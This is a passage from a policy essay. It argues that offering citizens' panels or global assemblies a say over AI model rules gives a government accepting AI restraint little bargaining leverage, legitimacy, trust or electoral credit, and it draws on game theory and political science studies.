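Hug and König add that the case studies in a 1993 book that Putnam co-edited gave hardly any general support to the simple version of the theory. So domestic constraints sometimes help a government in negotiations, mainly when the other governments need its agreement and its public or parliament is known to be sceptical.

### Why a say over model rules does not tie a government's hands

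Premise 2 therefore needs an exception. A government can gain leverage from people it does not control if they can block its deal, if the other side has a fair idea of what those people would accept, and if the other side wants agreement enough to make concessions. Denmark and Ireland met these conditions better than Greece did.

A citizens' panel on model rules does not meet the first of these conditions. Its members would give their views on how AI systems should behave after their government had accepted restraint, and the restraint would continue even if they disliked a rule. A minister could tell the offering state that "my citizens on the panel would never accept this," but the panel's objection could not stop the deal. If the panel were only advisory, its objection might not even stop the rule.

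A global assembly is even further from a national veto, because it pools many nations. Even one ten times the size of the 2021 climate assembly would have only about 6 members from a country of 50 million. They would be too few to block a majority, and they would sit alongside people from the offering state. Even if the assembly as a whole could veto a model's rules, it would use that power on behalf of everyone, with no particular connection to one country's terms.

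A national panel that could veto how a foreign model behaved in its country is a harder case. A developer that wanted to sell there would have to satisfy the panel, and the government might get better terms by pointing to its veto. But the government could set up such a panel without accepting restraint, just as it could set conditions on its public contracts.

### If citizens had to approve restraint

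The position would change if the forgoing state's own law required a citizens' assembly to approve AI restraint, because its members would then hold a veto over their country's deal, as Danish and Irish voters did. If the offering state believed that the government could not give the members orders, their independence would give the government leverage, and the control dilemma would largely disappear. If ministers picked the members, the offering state would have little reason to believe in the veto, just as Schelling's seller would have little reason to believe in a bet between the buyer and his brother.

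To strengthen its government's position, an assembly would have to exist, and preferably state its minimum terms, while the negotiators were still talking. Similarly, Hug and Schulz left France out of the referendum countries because President Chirac announced the French vote in July 2004, after the governments had settled the text. Once the assembly had approved the deal, it would lose its leverage, as the non-nuclear states did after 1995, unless the law required it to renew its approval every few years.

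The assembly might also be more willing than the government to accept restraint. If its members feared advanced AI more than ministers did, they might approve anything from 20 upwards. The vote would then not help the government, and the offering state could appeal directly to the citizens. Putnam describes a similar case from 1977, when the International Monetary Fund consulted Italy's unions and left-wing parties directly to build support for its loan conditions.

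Some governments could not use the tactic convincingly. Putnam notes that diplomats for an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim that pressure at home rules out a bad deal. A one-party state that set up an assembly by lottery would have trouble persuading anyone that the assembly might refuse. But ratification does not have to be democratic. Putnam's example is the special role that Japan's military played in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. China's negotiators could more plausibly say that their army might reject a deal than that a panel of citizens might.

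The offering state can also point to a domestic veto. An American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and during the Panama Canal talks the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators had to agree. If the Senate would accept AI terms only up to 48 on the scale, and the forgoing state's assembly would reject anything below 50, there would be no deal, even though the two governments would have settled at 45.

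A state that accepts restraint can give its own citizens a veto over its treaties by passing a law, and the resulting leverage comes from that law. The state offering compensation supplies nothing, so it cannot count the veto as something given in return for restraint.

A public veto would, however, make the offer of a say over model rules more useful. When citizens must ratify a deal, what they want matters to the government even if ministers do not want it themselves. Putnam argues that negotiators should value a side-payment by how much it raises the chance of ratification, rather than by its total worth to the country. Suppose a package is worth 55 to the government, which would get 30 by walking away, but the assembly rates the package at 48 and will approve nothing below 50. If the members would value a citizens' panel on model rules at 3, adding it secures their approval. The panel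 is then worth 25 to the government, which gets 55 instead of 30, though ministers may care nothing for the panel itself. It has that value only if it changes the result of the vote. Money for the regions that the undecided members come from might also change the result, and the offering state would choose whichever cost it less.

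## Legitimacy and assurance: what governments could gain without leverage

A government may need its people to accept a deal even when they have no power to vote it down. If they think an agreement on AI restraint cannot legitimately bind their country, ministers will struggle to keep its promises, and an opposition party can campaign on leaving. Giving citizens a say might prevent this by making the agreement more legitimate. Davies, for the Citizens' Track campaign, claims that participation "builds deep public legitimacy". Even if he is right, the other side of the bargain may get most of the benefit.

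### Whose legitimacy, and in whose eyes

Legitimacy is an audience's belief about a rule-maker, so a claim about it has to specify both. A deal on AI restraint involves at least three kinds of legitimacy.

| Whose legitimacy | In whose eyes | What more of it would bring | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement's | Publics and officials in all member states | Fewer breaches and withdrawals | All members |
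| The offering state's, as keeper of frontier AI | Governments and publics without frontier AI | Less resistance to its lead | The offering state |
| The forgoing government's, for accepting restraint | Its own public | Less anger over what the country gave up | The forgoing government |

In the formula for the value of a say, L counts only the benefits that reach the forgoing government. These include calmer politics at home and a share of the benefits of a more durable agreement, but little of what the offering state gains when others accept its lead.

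L could even be negative. A state that had accepted AI restraint might, like the non-nuclear states after 1995, have public complaint as one of its few remaining tools. It might want to protest that foreigners decide how its people's AI systems behave, but the protest would carry less weight if some of its own citizens sat on the panel that approved the rules.

How legitimate a rule looks depends as much on the audience as on who made it. In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) studied how international bodies make humanitarian wars look legitimate, using nine surveys and survey experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt and a survey of British members of parliament. NATO's approval raised support for intervention among Americans and Japanese, and once people knew NATO approved, the Security Council's approval added little. Neither body's approval had much effect on Egyptians, who responded more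 to the Arab League's. Chu's explanation is that people look to bodies that represent a group they feel they belong to.

If the same holds for AI, an assembly that represents all of humanity may persuade few people, because humanity is such a loose group. A forgoing government trying to calm its own public might get more from a regional assembly or a panel of its own citizens. This is an inference from public opinion about wars, and people may judge rules for a chatbot differently.

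### What governments pay for approval

Governments act as if legitimacy were valuable. In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, Voeten (2005) observed that since the 1991 Gulf War states have behaved as if failing to win the Council's approval would harm them. International organisations authorised 8% of American uses of force abroad during the Cold War, but 32% between 1989 and 1998.

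The leading powers also seek more than the nine votes they need. The Council adopted 89% of its resolutions unanimously between 1989 and 2014. In *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, Mikulaschek (2017) tested whether unanimity increases public support at home. Dreher and colleagues cite this research for the gain of 6 to 10 percentage points.

He recruited 3,824 American adults online and had each read short descriptions of two invented crises. In one, a country with a weak army invaded its neighbour. In the other, a genocide had killed more than 13,000 civilians and the United States could stop it without a major effort. Most respondents also read a randomly chosen sentence about how the Security Council had reacted. Respondents then said whether they favoured American military action. For the invasion, they also said whether they would blame the US government if the war took longer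 and cost more than expected.

| What respondents read about the Security Council | Favoured force (invasion) | Favoured force (genocide) | Would blame the US government (invasion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval | 75% | 85% | 20% |
| Approval, with three small states against | 65% | 79% | 26% |
| No approval because of a Russian veto | about 62% | 76% | 34% |
| No approval because most countries were opposed | 54% | 74% | 44% |

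Support for the invasion response fell ten points when three small states voted against it, almost as much as when Russia vetoed it. Small states' votes can therefore be worth buying even when a resolution would pass without them, which fits the aid that temporary members receive. The effect was largest among people who trusted the Council and very small among the 13% who did not trust it at all.

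Mikulaschek also found that unanimity seemed to work by making people expect that other countries would share the burden, that the benefits would justify the costs, and that the war would have a stronger legal basis. It did not work by changing their view of whether the war was moral. His respondents were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and they were reacting to a short description of a hypothetical war. The pattern does not seem to be limited to Americans, however. In a survey experiment in Brazil and China, UN approval had a larger effect on support for using force than whether the target was a democracy.

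The blame figures are the most relevant to AI restraint. A leader who takes a risk with wide foreign approval has some protection from blame if it goes badly, and accepting restraint would be that kind of risk. But respondents in these experiments learned about the approval of other governments, not the views of a panel of ordinary citizens.

### Approval as something the forgoing state gives

In the Security Council cases, the state that wants to act pays the states whose approval it wants. In a deal on AI restraint, the offering state would be in the position of the United States, because it would keep building a technology that frightens other countries and so would need approval. The forgoing state's citizens could supply some of that approval by taking part, so their panel would at least partly benefit the offering state.

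A foreign people's approval, and not only their government's, is valuable to a leader. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, asked 3,360 Americans about a US intervention to rescue a minority from ethnic cleansing by the government of a fictional country. Each person judged ten versions, which varied at random in whether the minority consented, how many civilians would probably die, and how likely the mission was to succeed. When people had to choose between versions, consent raised support about as much as a better chance of success did. Consent mattered less than civilian deaths, but it raised support even when the intervention would cost nothing, and across party, race and gender.

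American leaders seem to have known this for a long time. Before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators, and Dill and colleagues note that US officials have claimed a local welcome for nearly every major war since 1990, usually without checking. A citizens' panel would give a government that offers participation better evidence for a similar claim. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI restraint, which is not a rescue. Still, an American president or a developer would want to be able to say that people from forty countries helped write the rules.

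The organisation that hosts the seat may gain as well. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse argue in *A Seat at the Table* (2024) that citizens view the United Nations more favourably after their country joins the Security Council, partly because they prefer organisations in which their country has influence. A body that approves model rules could similarly win goodwill by giving places to people from forgoing states.

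That goodwill has practical uses. Binder and Heupel point out that the Security Council has great powers but cannot enforce its decisions by itself, so its authority depends on states accepting it. An AI agreement would similarly depend on governments to report violations, admit inspectors and block chip exports.

In the invented example, a panel was worth 5 to the forgoing government and left it 25 short. Suppose the same panel is worth 20 to the offering state, because other countries then resist its lead less. The forgoing government could reasonably ask for half of that, or 10, in money. Its shortfall would drop to 15, but most of its compensation would then be money, paid in return for the panel.

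The government might struggle to get anything in return for the legitimacy its citizens' participation provides. It cannot promise their approval, for the same reasons that it cannot easily trade their votes. It also cannot always stop them from taking part, because a developer can recruit people over the internet without asking their government, as OpenAI did in 19 countries. The offering state may also get much of the legitimacy without offering anything for it. Chu cites an experiment in which a government raised support among foreign publics just by seeking the Security Council's approval, even when a permanent member then blocked it. If consultation alone brings that much legitimacy, the offering state has little reason to let the citizens decide anything.

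### Acceptance at home

Defenders of the offer can answer that the government forgoing AI needs legitimacy too. Restraint would last for years, and voters would watch foreign companies get rich from a technology their own country had given up. The government might find the sacrifice easier to defend if it could point to its citizens' role in shaping that technology.

Rose (2026) makes a broader version of this case in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. He argues that public anxiety about AI is a political liability for governments and that consulting people can rebuild trust. His main evidence is Audrey Tang's finding that citizens' trust in Taiwan rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, while the government was introducing new ways to consult them. Tang led many of those reforms, and much else changed over that period. In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament, and in 2020 the government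 was winning wide praise for containing Covid-19.

Experiments separate the effect of a citizens' panel from events like these. The political scientists Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran one online with 3,102 people in Belgium and published it in 2023. Respondents read about a political decision made either by elected representatives alone or after a panel of citizens had given advice. Compared with an ordinary decision, political support was higher when the government adopted all of the panel's recommendations and lower when it rejected them.

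That is a warning for a forgoing government. The Belgian government that convened the panel could choose to follow its advice, but under an AI agreement a foreign developer would make that choice, and the forgoing government would face the public's disappointment. If the developer adopted only part of the panel's advice, as OpenAI did after its 2025 consultation, ministers who had presented the panel as the country's reward for restraint might have less support than if they had taken money.

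Research on global institutions is more encouraging, though it concerns what people want and not how they react afterwards. Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between designs for the United Nations. Respondents widely supported giving more control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. Their preferences also depended on whether a reform would raise or lower their own country's influence. A global assembly in which a country has six of a thousand members would appeal to people who want direct representation, but it would give that country's public little sense of having gained influence.

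A more serious weakness is that the panel would have a say over the wrong decision. People who resent the loss of a national AI programme would resent a choice their government made without them, and a vote on how a foreign chatbot discusses religion would not address that. An assembly on whether to accept restraint at all might, but the government can hold one itself, so the offering state would again be supplying nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI and democratic publics gives another reason for doubt, arguing that research has concentrated too much on temporary panels and should look instead at the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. A hundred citizens who have spent weeks on the evidence may come to accept the rules while millions of others never hear of them.

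How much acceptance a government needs also varies. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of US adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Where the public feels this way, restraint might be popular, and a government would not need much help to defend it. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies) cites a 2025 KPMG survey in which 70% of people across 42 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. But people who want regulation may not want their own country to stop while others continue, which is what a government forgoing AI would have to defend.

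Many governments do not face voters in free elections. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a count of 91 autocracies and 88 democracies. Autocrats also worry about public anger, but they have other ways to manage it. A panel they cannot control might create more anger than it prevents.

Some rough numbers show how much a panel would have to reduce the risk of a backlash for this reply to work. Suppose the forgoing government's loss of 100 already includes a 30% chance of a backlash at home that would cost it 60, which accounts for 18 of the 100. A panel that cut the chance to 20% would be worth 6, and one that removed it completely would be worth 18. Adding the 5 from influence gives 23 at most, still short of 30. If a backlash would cost the government 100 instead, reducing the chance from 30% to 5% would be worth 25, which together with the 5 from influence would just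 fill the gap. The reply therefore works best for a shaky government with a proud and angry public, which is probably the hardest kind of public to win over with a panel.

### Trust in place of payment

Voeten argues instead that governments and citizens look to the Security Council's approval mainly for political reassurance about the consequences of using force, and much less for a judgment on whether the war is right. Such reassurance is valuable in its own right, and Landemore and Tang want their assembly to provide it.

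Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. No hunter prefers the hare, so a hunter takes it only after losing confidence in the others. In their version, the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one country or company can get by racing on alone.

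Suppose a state gets 10 if it and its rival both pace, 0 if it paces alone, and 6 if it races, whatever the rival does. If the state's trust, *t*, is the probability it gives to the rival pacing, then pacing is worth 10*t* on average and racing is worth 6, so pacing is better when *t* is above 60%. A state whose trust is 50% will race, even though it would prefer joint restraint. Anything that raises its trust to 65% will change its decision without any payment.

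Both sides need this trust, and each needs to know that the other has it. If Washington trusts Beijing but thinks Beijing still doubts Washington, it should expect Beijing to race, and so it has reason to race too. A public report that both governments receive at the same time is therefore more useful than a private assurance to either one.

All of this assumes that a country's payoff from racing while its rival holds back is only 6. In a true stag hunt, the hunter who leaves gets the same hare whether or not the others stay, but a country that races while its rival holds back might win a decisive lead. The higher that payoff is, the more a state must trust its rival before it will hold back too.

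| Payoff from racing while the rival paces | Trust needed before pacing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 6 | 60% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 9 | 86% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | No amount is enough |

At a payoff of 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 12*t* + 6(1 − *t*), which is always more than the 10*t* from pacing, so a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will pace. Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is like this, because a lead gained by racing "might ruin everyone, the leader included". Donald Trump's public position is closer to a payoff of 12. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September 2026, as quoted by Hendrix.

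The two views differ mainly over how dangerous it is to win. Suppose a safe victory is worth 14, an uncontrolled AI system that ruins the winner is worth 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing against a pacing rival is then worth less than 10 only if the winner expects a chance of ruin above about 29%. The chance would have to be about 57% to reduce that payoff to 6, as in the hunters' game. Few governments talk as if they believed either figure. An assembly might help by persuading leaders that the danger is real, although scientists could do that too.

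Even when trust alone cannot persuade a state to pace, it reduces the compensation needed. If the payoff from racing against a pacing rival is 12, a state needs a payment of at least 6 − 4*t* to pace, where *t* is its level of trust. That minimum is 4 when trust is 50% and 2.8 when trust is 80%. A state offering compensation could therefore save money by paying for better assurance.

When only one side stops building, the forgoing state cannot count its rival's restraint as a reward, so the deal is not a stag hunt. But the forgoing state still has to trust the offering state to keep its promises. Suppose a package would be worth 120 to a government if the offering state delivered everything and nothing if it broke its word, and the government values what it would give up at 100. Signing is then worthwhile only if the government is more than 83% confident that the offering state will deliver.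 Raising its confidence from 75% to 85% lifts the package's expected value from 90 to 102 without any further promises. A citizens' body that could raise confidence this much would be worth 12 to a government that had no control over it, and premise 1 would then be false.

### Whether citizens would raise trust

Citizens probably could not raise trust this much, because they cannot inspect laboratories, and Landemore and Tang themselves want verification alongside their assembly. A member of the public chosen by lottery cannot tell from a data centre's electricity use whether someone is training a forbidden model. An assembly would learn about secret work only from experts, officials or the companies.

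Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is keeping its promise to pace, and then receives a clean report, one that says the rival is complying. How much the report should change its mind depends on how likely a clean report would be if the rival were cheating. The figures below are invented and assume that an inspector captured by the rival always gives a clean report.

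| Who reports | Clean report if the rival paces | Clean report if the rival secretly races | Trust after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens without inspectors | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Inspectors with a 50% chance of capture | 97.5% | 60% | 62% |
| Inspectors with a 10% chance of capture | 95.5% | 28% | 77% |
| Inspectors whom the government fully trusts | 95% | 20% | 83% |

Citizens on their own barely raise the government's trust above 50%, and they do not get it to the 60% that pacing needs even in the easiest version of the game. Good inspectors raise it far more, and citizens could help by making the inspectors more credible. An assembly might help choose them, check who pays them, and ask in public whether anyone had refused them access. If that cut the suspected chance of capture from 50% to 10%, which is a generous assumption, trust after a clean report would rise from 62%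 to 77%. That would be above the 75% threshold in a game where racing alone has a payoff of 8. Other bodies, such as a panel of auditors from neutral countries, might do the same job with more expertise.

This would suit an assembly's abilities better than judging the evidence itself. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends asking citizens to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, and suggests they could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Either task could reassure a foreign government a little about how the offering state makes decisions, but not about whether a hidden project exists.

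A government could also signal that it intends to comply by agreeing to let independent citizens question staff at its laboratories in public, because a government that planned to cheat would have more to lose from this. The signal weakens as the citizens' access narrows, and if they see nothing secret, a dishonest government could agree as easily as an honest one.

Members who live under the government they are supposed to watch would also have trouble convincing outsiders, even if no government controlled the assembly. American officials would probably discount what Chinese members said about Chinese laboratories, since the Chinese government could punish them for unwelcome answers when they went home.

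Advocates tend to claim that assemblies build trust between states but not to test the claim. Davies tells the UN that a Citizens' Track could help reduce geopolitical tension by opening discussion of sensitive subjects such as military uses of AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, see "great potential" in an assembly that educates millions of people. Better-informed people might press their governments to slow down, which could make Washington and Beijing more likely to believe in each other's restraint. But this would work much better where the public can vote a government out, so Beijing would know that the pressure fell mainly on Washington.

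A global assembly may also come too late. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that, given a few years, the right approach would be face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. She adds that the world may not have that long. If so, governments would have to decide whether to trust each other before the assembly had met.

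## Domestic credit: whether leaders are rewarded for a say given to their people

A leader who accepted AI restraint might win votes for securing her people a say, even if most of them thought little about whether the agreement was legitimate. This gain is K in the formula for the value of a say. In the invented example, the citizens' panel leaves the government 25 short, so K would have to be large to make up the difference.

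A leader would be claiming credit for a say that someone else gave her people. Foreign aid raises the same question, because donors often send it straight to villages or clinics to keep it away from politicians. Researchers have measured whether the politicians gain support anyway.

### Mayors and village projects in the Philippines

In the 2000s the World Bank and the Philippine government ran a $182.4 million programme called KALAHI-CIDSS, which paid for roads, water systems, clinics and schools in poor villages. Economists at the University of the Philippines ranked municipalities by poverty, and the poorest quarter in each of the country's 40 poorest provinces qualified. The money went directly into village bank accounts. Village representatives chose the projects at meetings where mayors had no vote.

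Cruz and Schneider (2016), in *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming*, compared the 155 municipalities in the programme with others in the same provinces. Taking part raised the chance that the mayor or a relative won the 2007 election from 59% to 71%. They counted relatives because mayors can serve only three terms in a row and often pass the office to a spouse or child. The estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a true gain of about 1 to 20 points. The programme chose poor places, so poverty might have explained the result, but mayors in the same municipalities had no such advantage in the 1998 and 2001 elections, before the programme began.

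The mayors won by making themselves visible. Spending the money on supporters does not explain the gain, which also appeared in places where the programme had been announced but had not yet paid out. In a survey of 135 villages, mayors visited the participating villages 55% more often than the others, while midwives' visits did not clearly differ between the two groups. Billboards showed the mayor's picture prominently and the donor's name in small letters. One politician got around a ban on naming roads after serving politicians by naming one after his late father, who had the same surname.

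The case for offering a say would be stronger if leaders got credit before the benefit arrived. A leader could gain that credit when she signed the agreement, before an assembly had met or changed any rules, and the Philippine effect lasted up to three years after the announcement. However, the villagers there were expecting a road or a clinic and knew what those were worth, while citizens offered a say may be less sure of its value.

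### What people know about the source

Guiteras and Mobarak (2016), in *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?*, studied a programme in Bangladesh that randomly assigned sanitation subsidies in 346 communities with 16,600 households. Where the leader's role was unclear, people who benefited gave their local leader credit for the programme, even though it had reached them by chance, and leaders spent more time in those areas. The researchers later told some households that the subsidies came from a non-governmental organisation and that the local government had played no part in getting them. Support for the leader then fell back to its starting level. In another part of the study, a public lottery decided which households received a subsidy, and the winners gave the leader no more credit than the losers did.

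Information about the source of funding had a different effect in a second Bangladeshi study. *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy* (Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters, 2015) reports a survey of 2,294 people across the country in September 2014. Everyone watched a one-minute video about the Smiling Sun Clinics, a network partly funded by the United States that serves poor communities. About half saw a version with the logo of USAID, the American aid agency, and the interviewer then told them how much the United States had given. The rest saw only the clinics' own logo and heard nothing about funding.

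People who learned about the American money expressed slightly more confidence in their local government than those who did not. The difference was 0.26 on a three-point scale among people who had used the clinics or whose family or friends had, and there was none among everyone else. Confidence in the national government did not change.

These two results are compatible if credit depends mainly on who people think obtained the benefit. The households in the sanitation study learned that their local government had done nothing. People who watched the clinic video learned only who had paid, so they could still suppose that someone local had brought the clinic to their area. A survey that Cruz and Schneider used from two other Philippine provinces is consistent with this. In 239 of the 608 cases where respondents correctly said that the mayor had not funded a project, they still credited him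 with starting it.

In India, telling people about foreign aid earned their leaders no credit. *Does information about foreign aid change how people view their own government?* (Dietrich and Winters, 2015) describes a 2012 online survey in which people read one of five versions of a text about an HIV/AIDS project, four of which named a foreign funder. Most of the groups that read about foreign funding became more likely to say that foreign aid supports social services, but their opinions of the prime minister, parliament and local government did not change.

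National governments would sign an agreement on AI restraint, so it matters that national leaders gained nothing in either the Indian or the second Bangladeshi study. Cruz and Schneider expect national politicians to have even more opportunities to claim credit than mayors do, but they did not test this. Under an international agreement, national leaders would at least not have to compete with mayors for the credit.

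Later researchers have mostly asked whether outside aid damages a state's standing with its citizens. *Foreign Aid and State-Society Relations* (Blair and Winters, 2020) introduces a collection of studies that found little sign of this. Any harm seems to come from governments investing less in their own institutions when donors pay for services. *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy* (Blair and Roessler, 2021) compares American and Chinese aid to Africa using surveys, experiments and behavioural games in Liberia, along with data from six countries. It finds that aid, if anything, made states look more legitimate. A government that accepts AI restraint therefore need not fear that a foreign-funded citizens' panel would make it look weak, but these findings do not show that the panel would help it win an election.

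In Bangladesh, Winters, Dietrich and Mahmud found in *Aiding the Virtuous Circle* that people took foreign aid as a sign that their government was competent. The effect was particularly large among those who thought the country very corrupt, perhaps because people who expect little of their government are more impressed when it seems to have secured something.

### Would people credit a leader for an assembly?

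A leader gains credit for a benefit only if people notice it, value it and believe that the leader brought it. If the offering state guaranteed a country of 50 million people 300 places in a global assembly, there would be one place for about every 167,000 people.

Most people would probably not notice. If each member told 200 others, 60,000 people would hear of it, or about one in 800. News coverage would reach many more, and the leader could advertise the places herself, but advertising may not do much. Only 24% of the Bangladeshi respondents who watched a video with the USAID logo on screen throughout could name the United States as the clinics' main funder immediately afterwards, compared with 11% of those who saw the other version. Most of the rest said they did not know.

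Citizens would find the assembly even harder to value. The extra confidence in Bangladesh came from people with some experience of the clinics, and almost nobody would have direct experience of the assembly. People would encounter its work when they used a chatbot, but they could not see how the chatbot would have answered under different rules. Few villagers object to a clinic, but the assembly's recommendations would divide people. For example, a rule that lets a model criticise religion more freely would please some voters and anger others.

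A leader who had negotiated the places would not need to pretend as the mayors did. But to protect the assembly's independence, the organisers would choose the members by lottery and would have to insist that her government had no part in the choice. In the sanitation study, leaders got no extra credit once people knew that the local government had played no part, or that a lottery had decided. She could still say truthfully that she had won the places without deciding who filled them, but that is a complicated message for a campaign.

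Voters who did connect her with the assembly would also connect her with what she gave up to get it. The Philippine mayors did not have this problem, because their towns got new roads without having to close anything in return.

A weakness in any one of these conditions limits how many votes a leader can gain. If 20% of voters notice the assembly, half of those value it and half of those credit the leader, she has pleased 5% of voters, and not all of them will change their vote.

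Even an effect as large as the one in the Philippines might not be enough. A panel that raised the leader's chance of re-election by 12 percentage points would be worth 25 to her only if she valued another term at about 208, roughly twice the 100 that her government loses by accepting restraint. Some leaders may care that much about staying in office, but if the effect were 2 points, she would have to value another term at 1,250.

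### Jobs, data centres and model access

The offering state could spend the same money on benefits that are easier to campaign on.

| Benefit | Would people notice it? | Would they value it? | Would they link it to the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 places in an assembly | Few would | Opinions would differ | Partly, but the lottery gets in the way |
| Jobs at a new factory or office | Yes, in the area | Yes, especially those who get them | Yes, if she announces them |
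| A data centre | Yes, in the area | Mixed | Yes, if she opens it |
| Free access to leading models | Yes, if they use it | Yes, if it beats what they had | Perhaps, but the developer's name is on the screen |

A data centre is the closest match to the Philippine projects, because a leader can hold an opening ceremony for it. However, it employs few people once construction ends, and people living nearby may complain about the electricity and water it uses.

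Free access to the best models would reach millions of people, who would learn its value by using it, as the Bangladeshi patients did with the clinics. They might thank the developer instead of the government. A leader could deal with this much as the mayors dealt with the World Bank, for instance by putting the service behind a national login page with her government's emblem on it.

The assembly might earn a leader more credit with a smaller audience. In the Bangladeshi clinic survey, extra confidence in local government was also concentrated among people who were politically active or had completed secondary school. Such people are the most likely to follow an assembly and to resent depending on foreign AI. A leader whose party relies on them could gain credit from the assembly that she would not get from a data centre in a distant province.

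### Leaders who need few supporters and leaders who need many

Some mayors in the Philippines disliked the KALAHI rules, although they benefited from them. Early on, a group of them petitioned for the money to pass through the municipality before it reached the villages. They wanted control of the money as well as credit for the projects.

One explanation is selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in a 2003 book. The selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship, while in a democracy it is about half the voters. A leader stays in office by making the coalition's members better off than a rival would. The leader can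 give them private benefits that only they receive, such as money, contracts and jobs, or provide public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean air or a good legal system. Private benefits work well when the coalition is small, but in a large coalition each member's share is so small that public goods become the better choice.

A citizens' say is a public good, so its value to a leader should depend heavily on the size of the leader's coalition. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and each would value a citizens' panel at $2 a year if they knew about it. The panel costs the offering state $5 million a year to run, and that state could instead give the leader the $5 million in cash to hand out. The table shows what each option would be worth in total to the leader's supporters.

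| Option | Leader who needs 1,000 supporters | Leader who needs 5 million supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, if every supporter knows about it | $2,000 | $10 million |
| Panel, if one supporter in ten knows about it | $200 | $1 million |
| Cash to hand out | $5 million | $5 million |

The leader with 1,000 supporters would always take the cash, which gives each of them $5,000. The leader with 5 million supporters would prefer the panel only if more than half of those supporters knew about it. The panel would also benefit the millions of people outside each coalition, but neither leader needs their support.

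In 2009 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith applied the theory to foreign aid, treating aid as a way for donors to buy policy changes. A leader with a small coalition can adopt a policy that the whole country dislikes in return for little aid, because he only has to compensate the few people who keep him in power. Such a leader might therefore accept AI restraint for little compensation. He would need more if those few people included generals who wanted military AI or owners of companies that would have to stop building it, and it would have to be something he could pass on to them, such as weapons or contracts. Places in an assembly would help only if he could give them to his supporters' relatives, which a lottery is designed to prevent.

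Political scientists dispute the evidence for the theory. Its proponents measured the size of the coalition partly by how openly a country recruits its leaders and how freely its parties compete, which are also standard measures of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the supposed effects of coalition size disappeared in an analysis that controlled properly for democracy. The theory's proponents defended it with new tests. The dispute makes little difference to the offer of a say, because either account predicts that elected leaders have more reason than dictators to care about benefits for the whole public.

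### An assembly that criticises its own government

Elected leaders also have reason to fear an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests and promised to send its proposals to parliament, voters or regulators "without filter". In June 2020 its 150 members presented 149 proposals, and he accepted all but three. The government then weakened or delayed many of the rest. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge its response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for taking up their proposals, and the low mark was widely reported.

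Macron could have earned a better mark by adopting more of the proposals, but a leader who had accepted AI restraint would have to rely on a foreign developer to adopt what citizens proposed.

An assembly on model rules could also embarrass a government. Members might ask for a model to speak frankly about a corruption scandal or the army's conduct in a past war, and opposition parties could quote them. Members would also need briefings on the agreement itself. If they learned that their government had received money for accepting restraint, they might ask where it had gone.

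The mayors in the Philippines had reason to worry about questions like that. In *Buying Informed Voters*, Cruz, Keefer and Labonne found in a survey experiment that telling voters that municipalities had development funds available significantly reduced support for the current mayor. When they gave voters similar information before a real election, with the candidates' knowledge, mayors bought more votes in those areas to make up for lost support. Voters can also turn against leaders who claim too much credit. Filipinos have posted photographs online of the most shameless billboards as part of a campaign against "epal", slang for people angling for credit.

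Criticism from the assembly can sometimes help the government at home. If the assembly attacked the developer or the offering state, the leader could present herself as standing up for her people against foreigners. This would help her mainly in countries where the public already resented the deal, and it would give the offering state a reason to regret paying for the assembly.

K therefore has to include the risk as well as the reward. Suppose the places in the assembly would bring a leader credit worth 8, and a public quarrel with the assembly would lose her 20. The offer adds to her domestic support only if the chance of a quarrel is below 40%. She could lower that chance by keeping sensitive subjects off the agenda, but people would then have less reason to believe that she had won them a real say. A ruler with a small coalition would get almost no credit. If he gained 0.5 and a quarrel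 would still lose him 20, a 2.5% chance of a quarrel would cancel the gain, even before counting any fear of letting outsiders give his people a platform.

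## Narrative control: a citizens' channel as a gain for one government and a loss for another

A government that fears giving its citizens a platform may have a rival that wants them to have one. The narrative-control reply to premise 1 starts from this conflict, and it works only if AI models affect what people hear about governments enough for governments to care.

### How a government's story gets into AI models

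People in many countries now ask chatbots about wars, leaders and protests, and usually get a single answer instead of a list of competing sources. A government can influence that answer through the text the model learns from or the rules its developer must obey.

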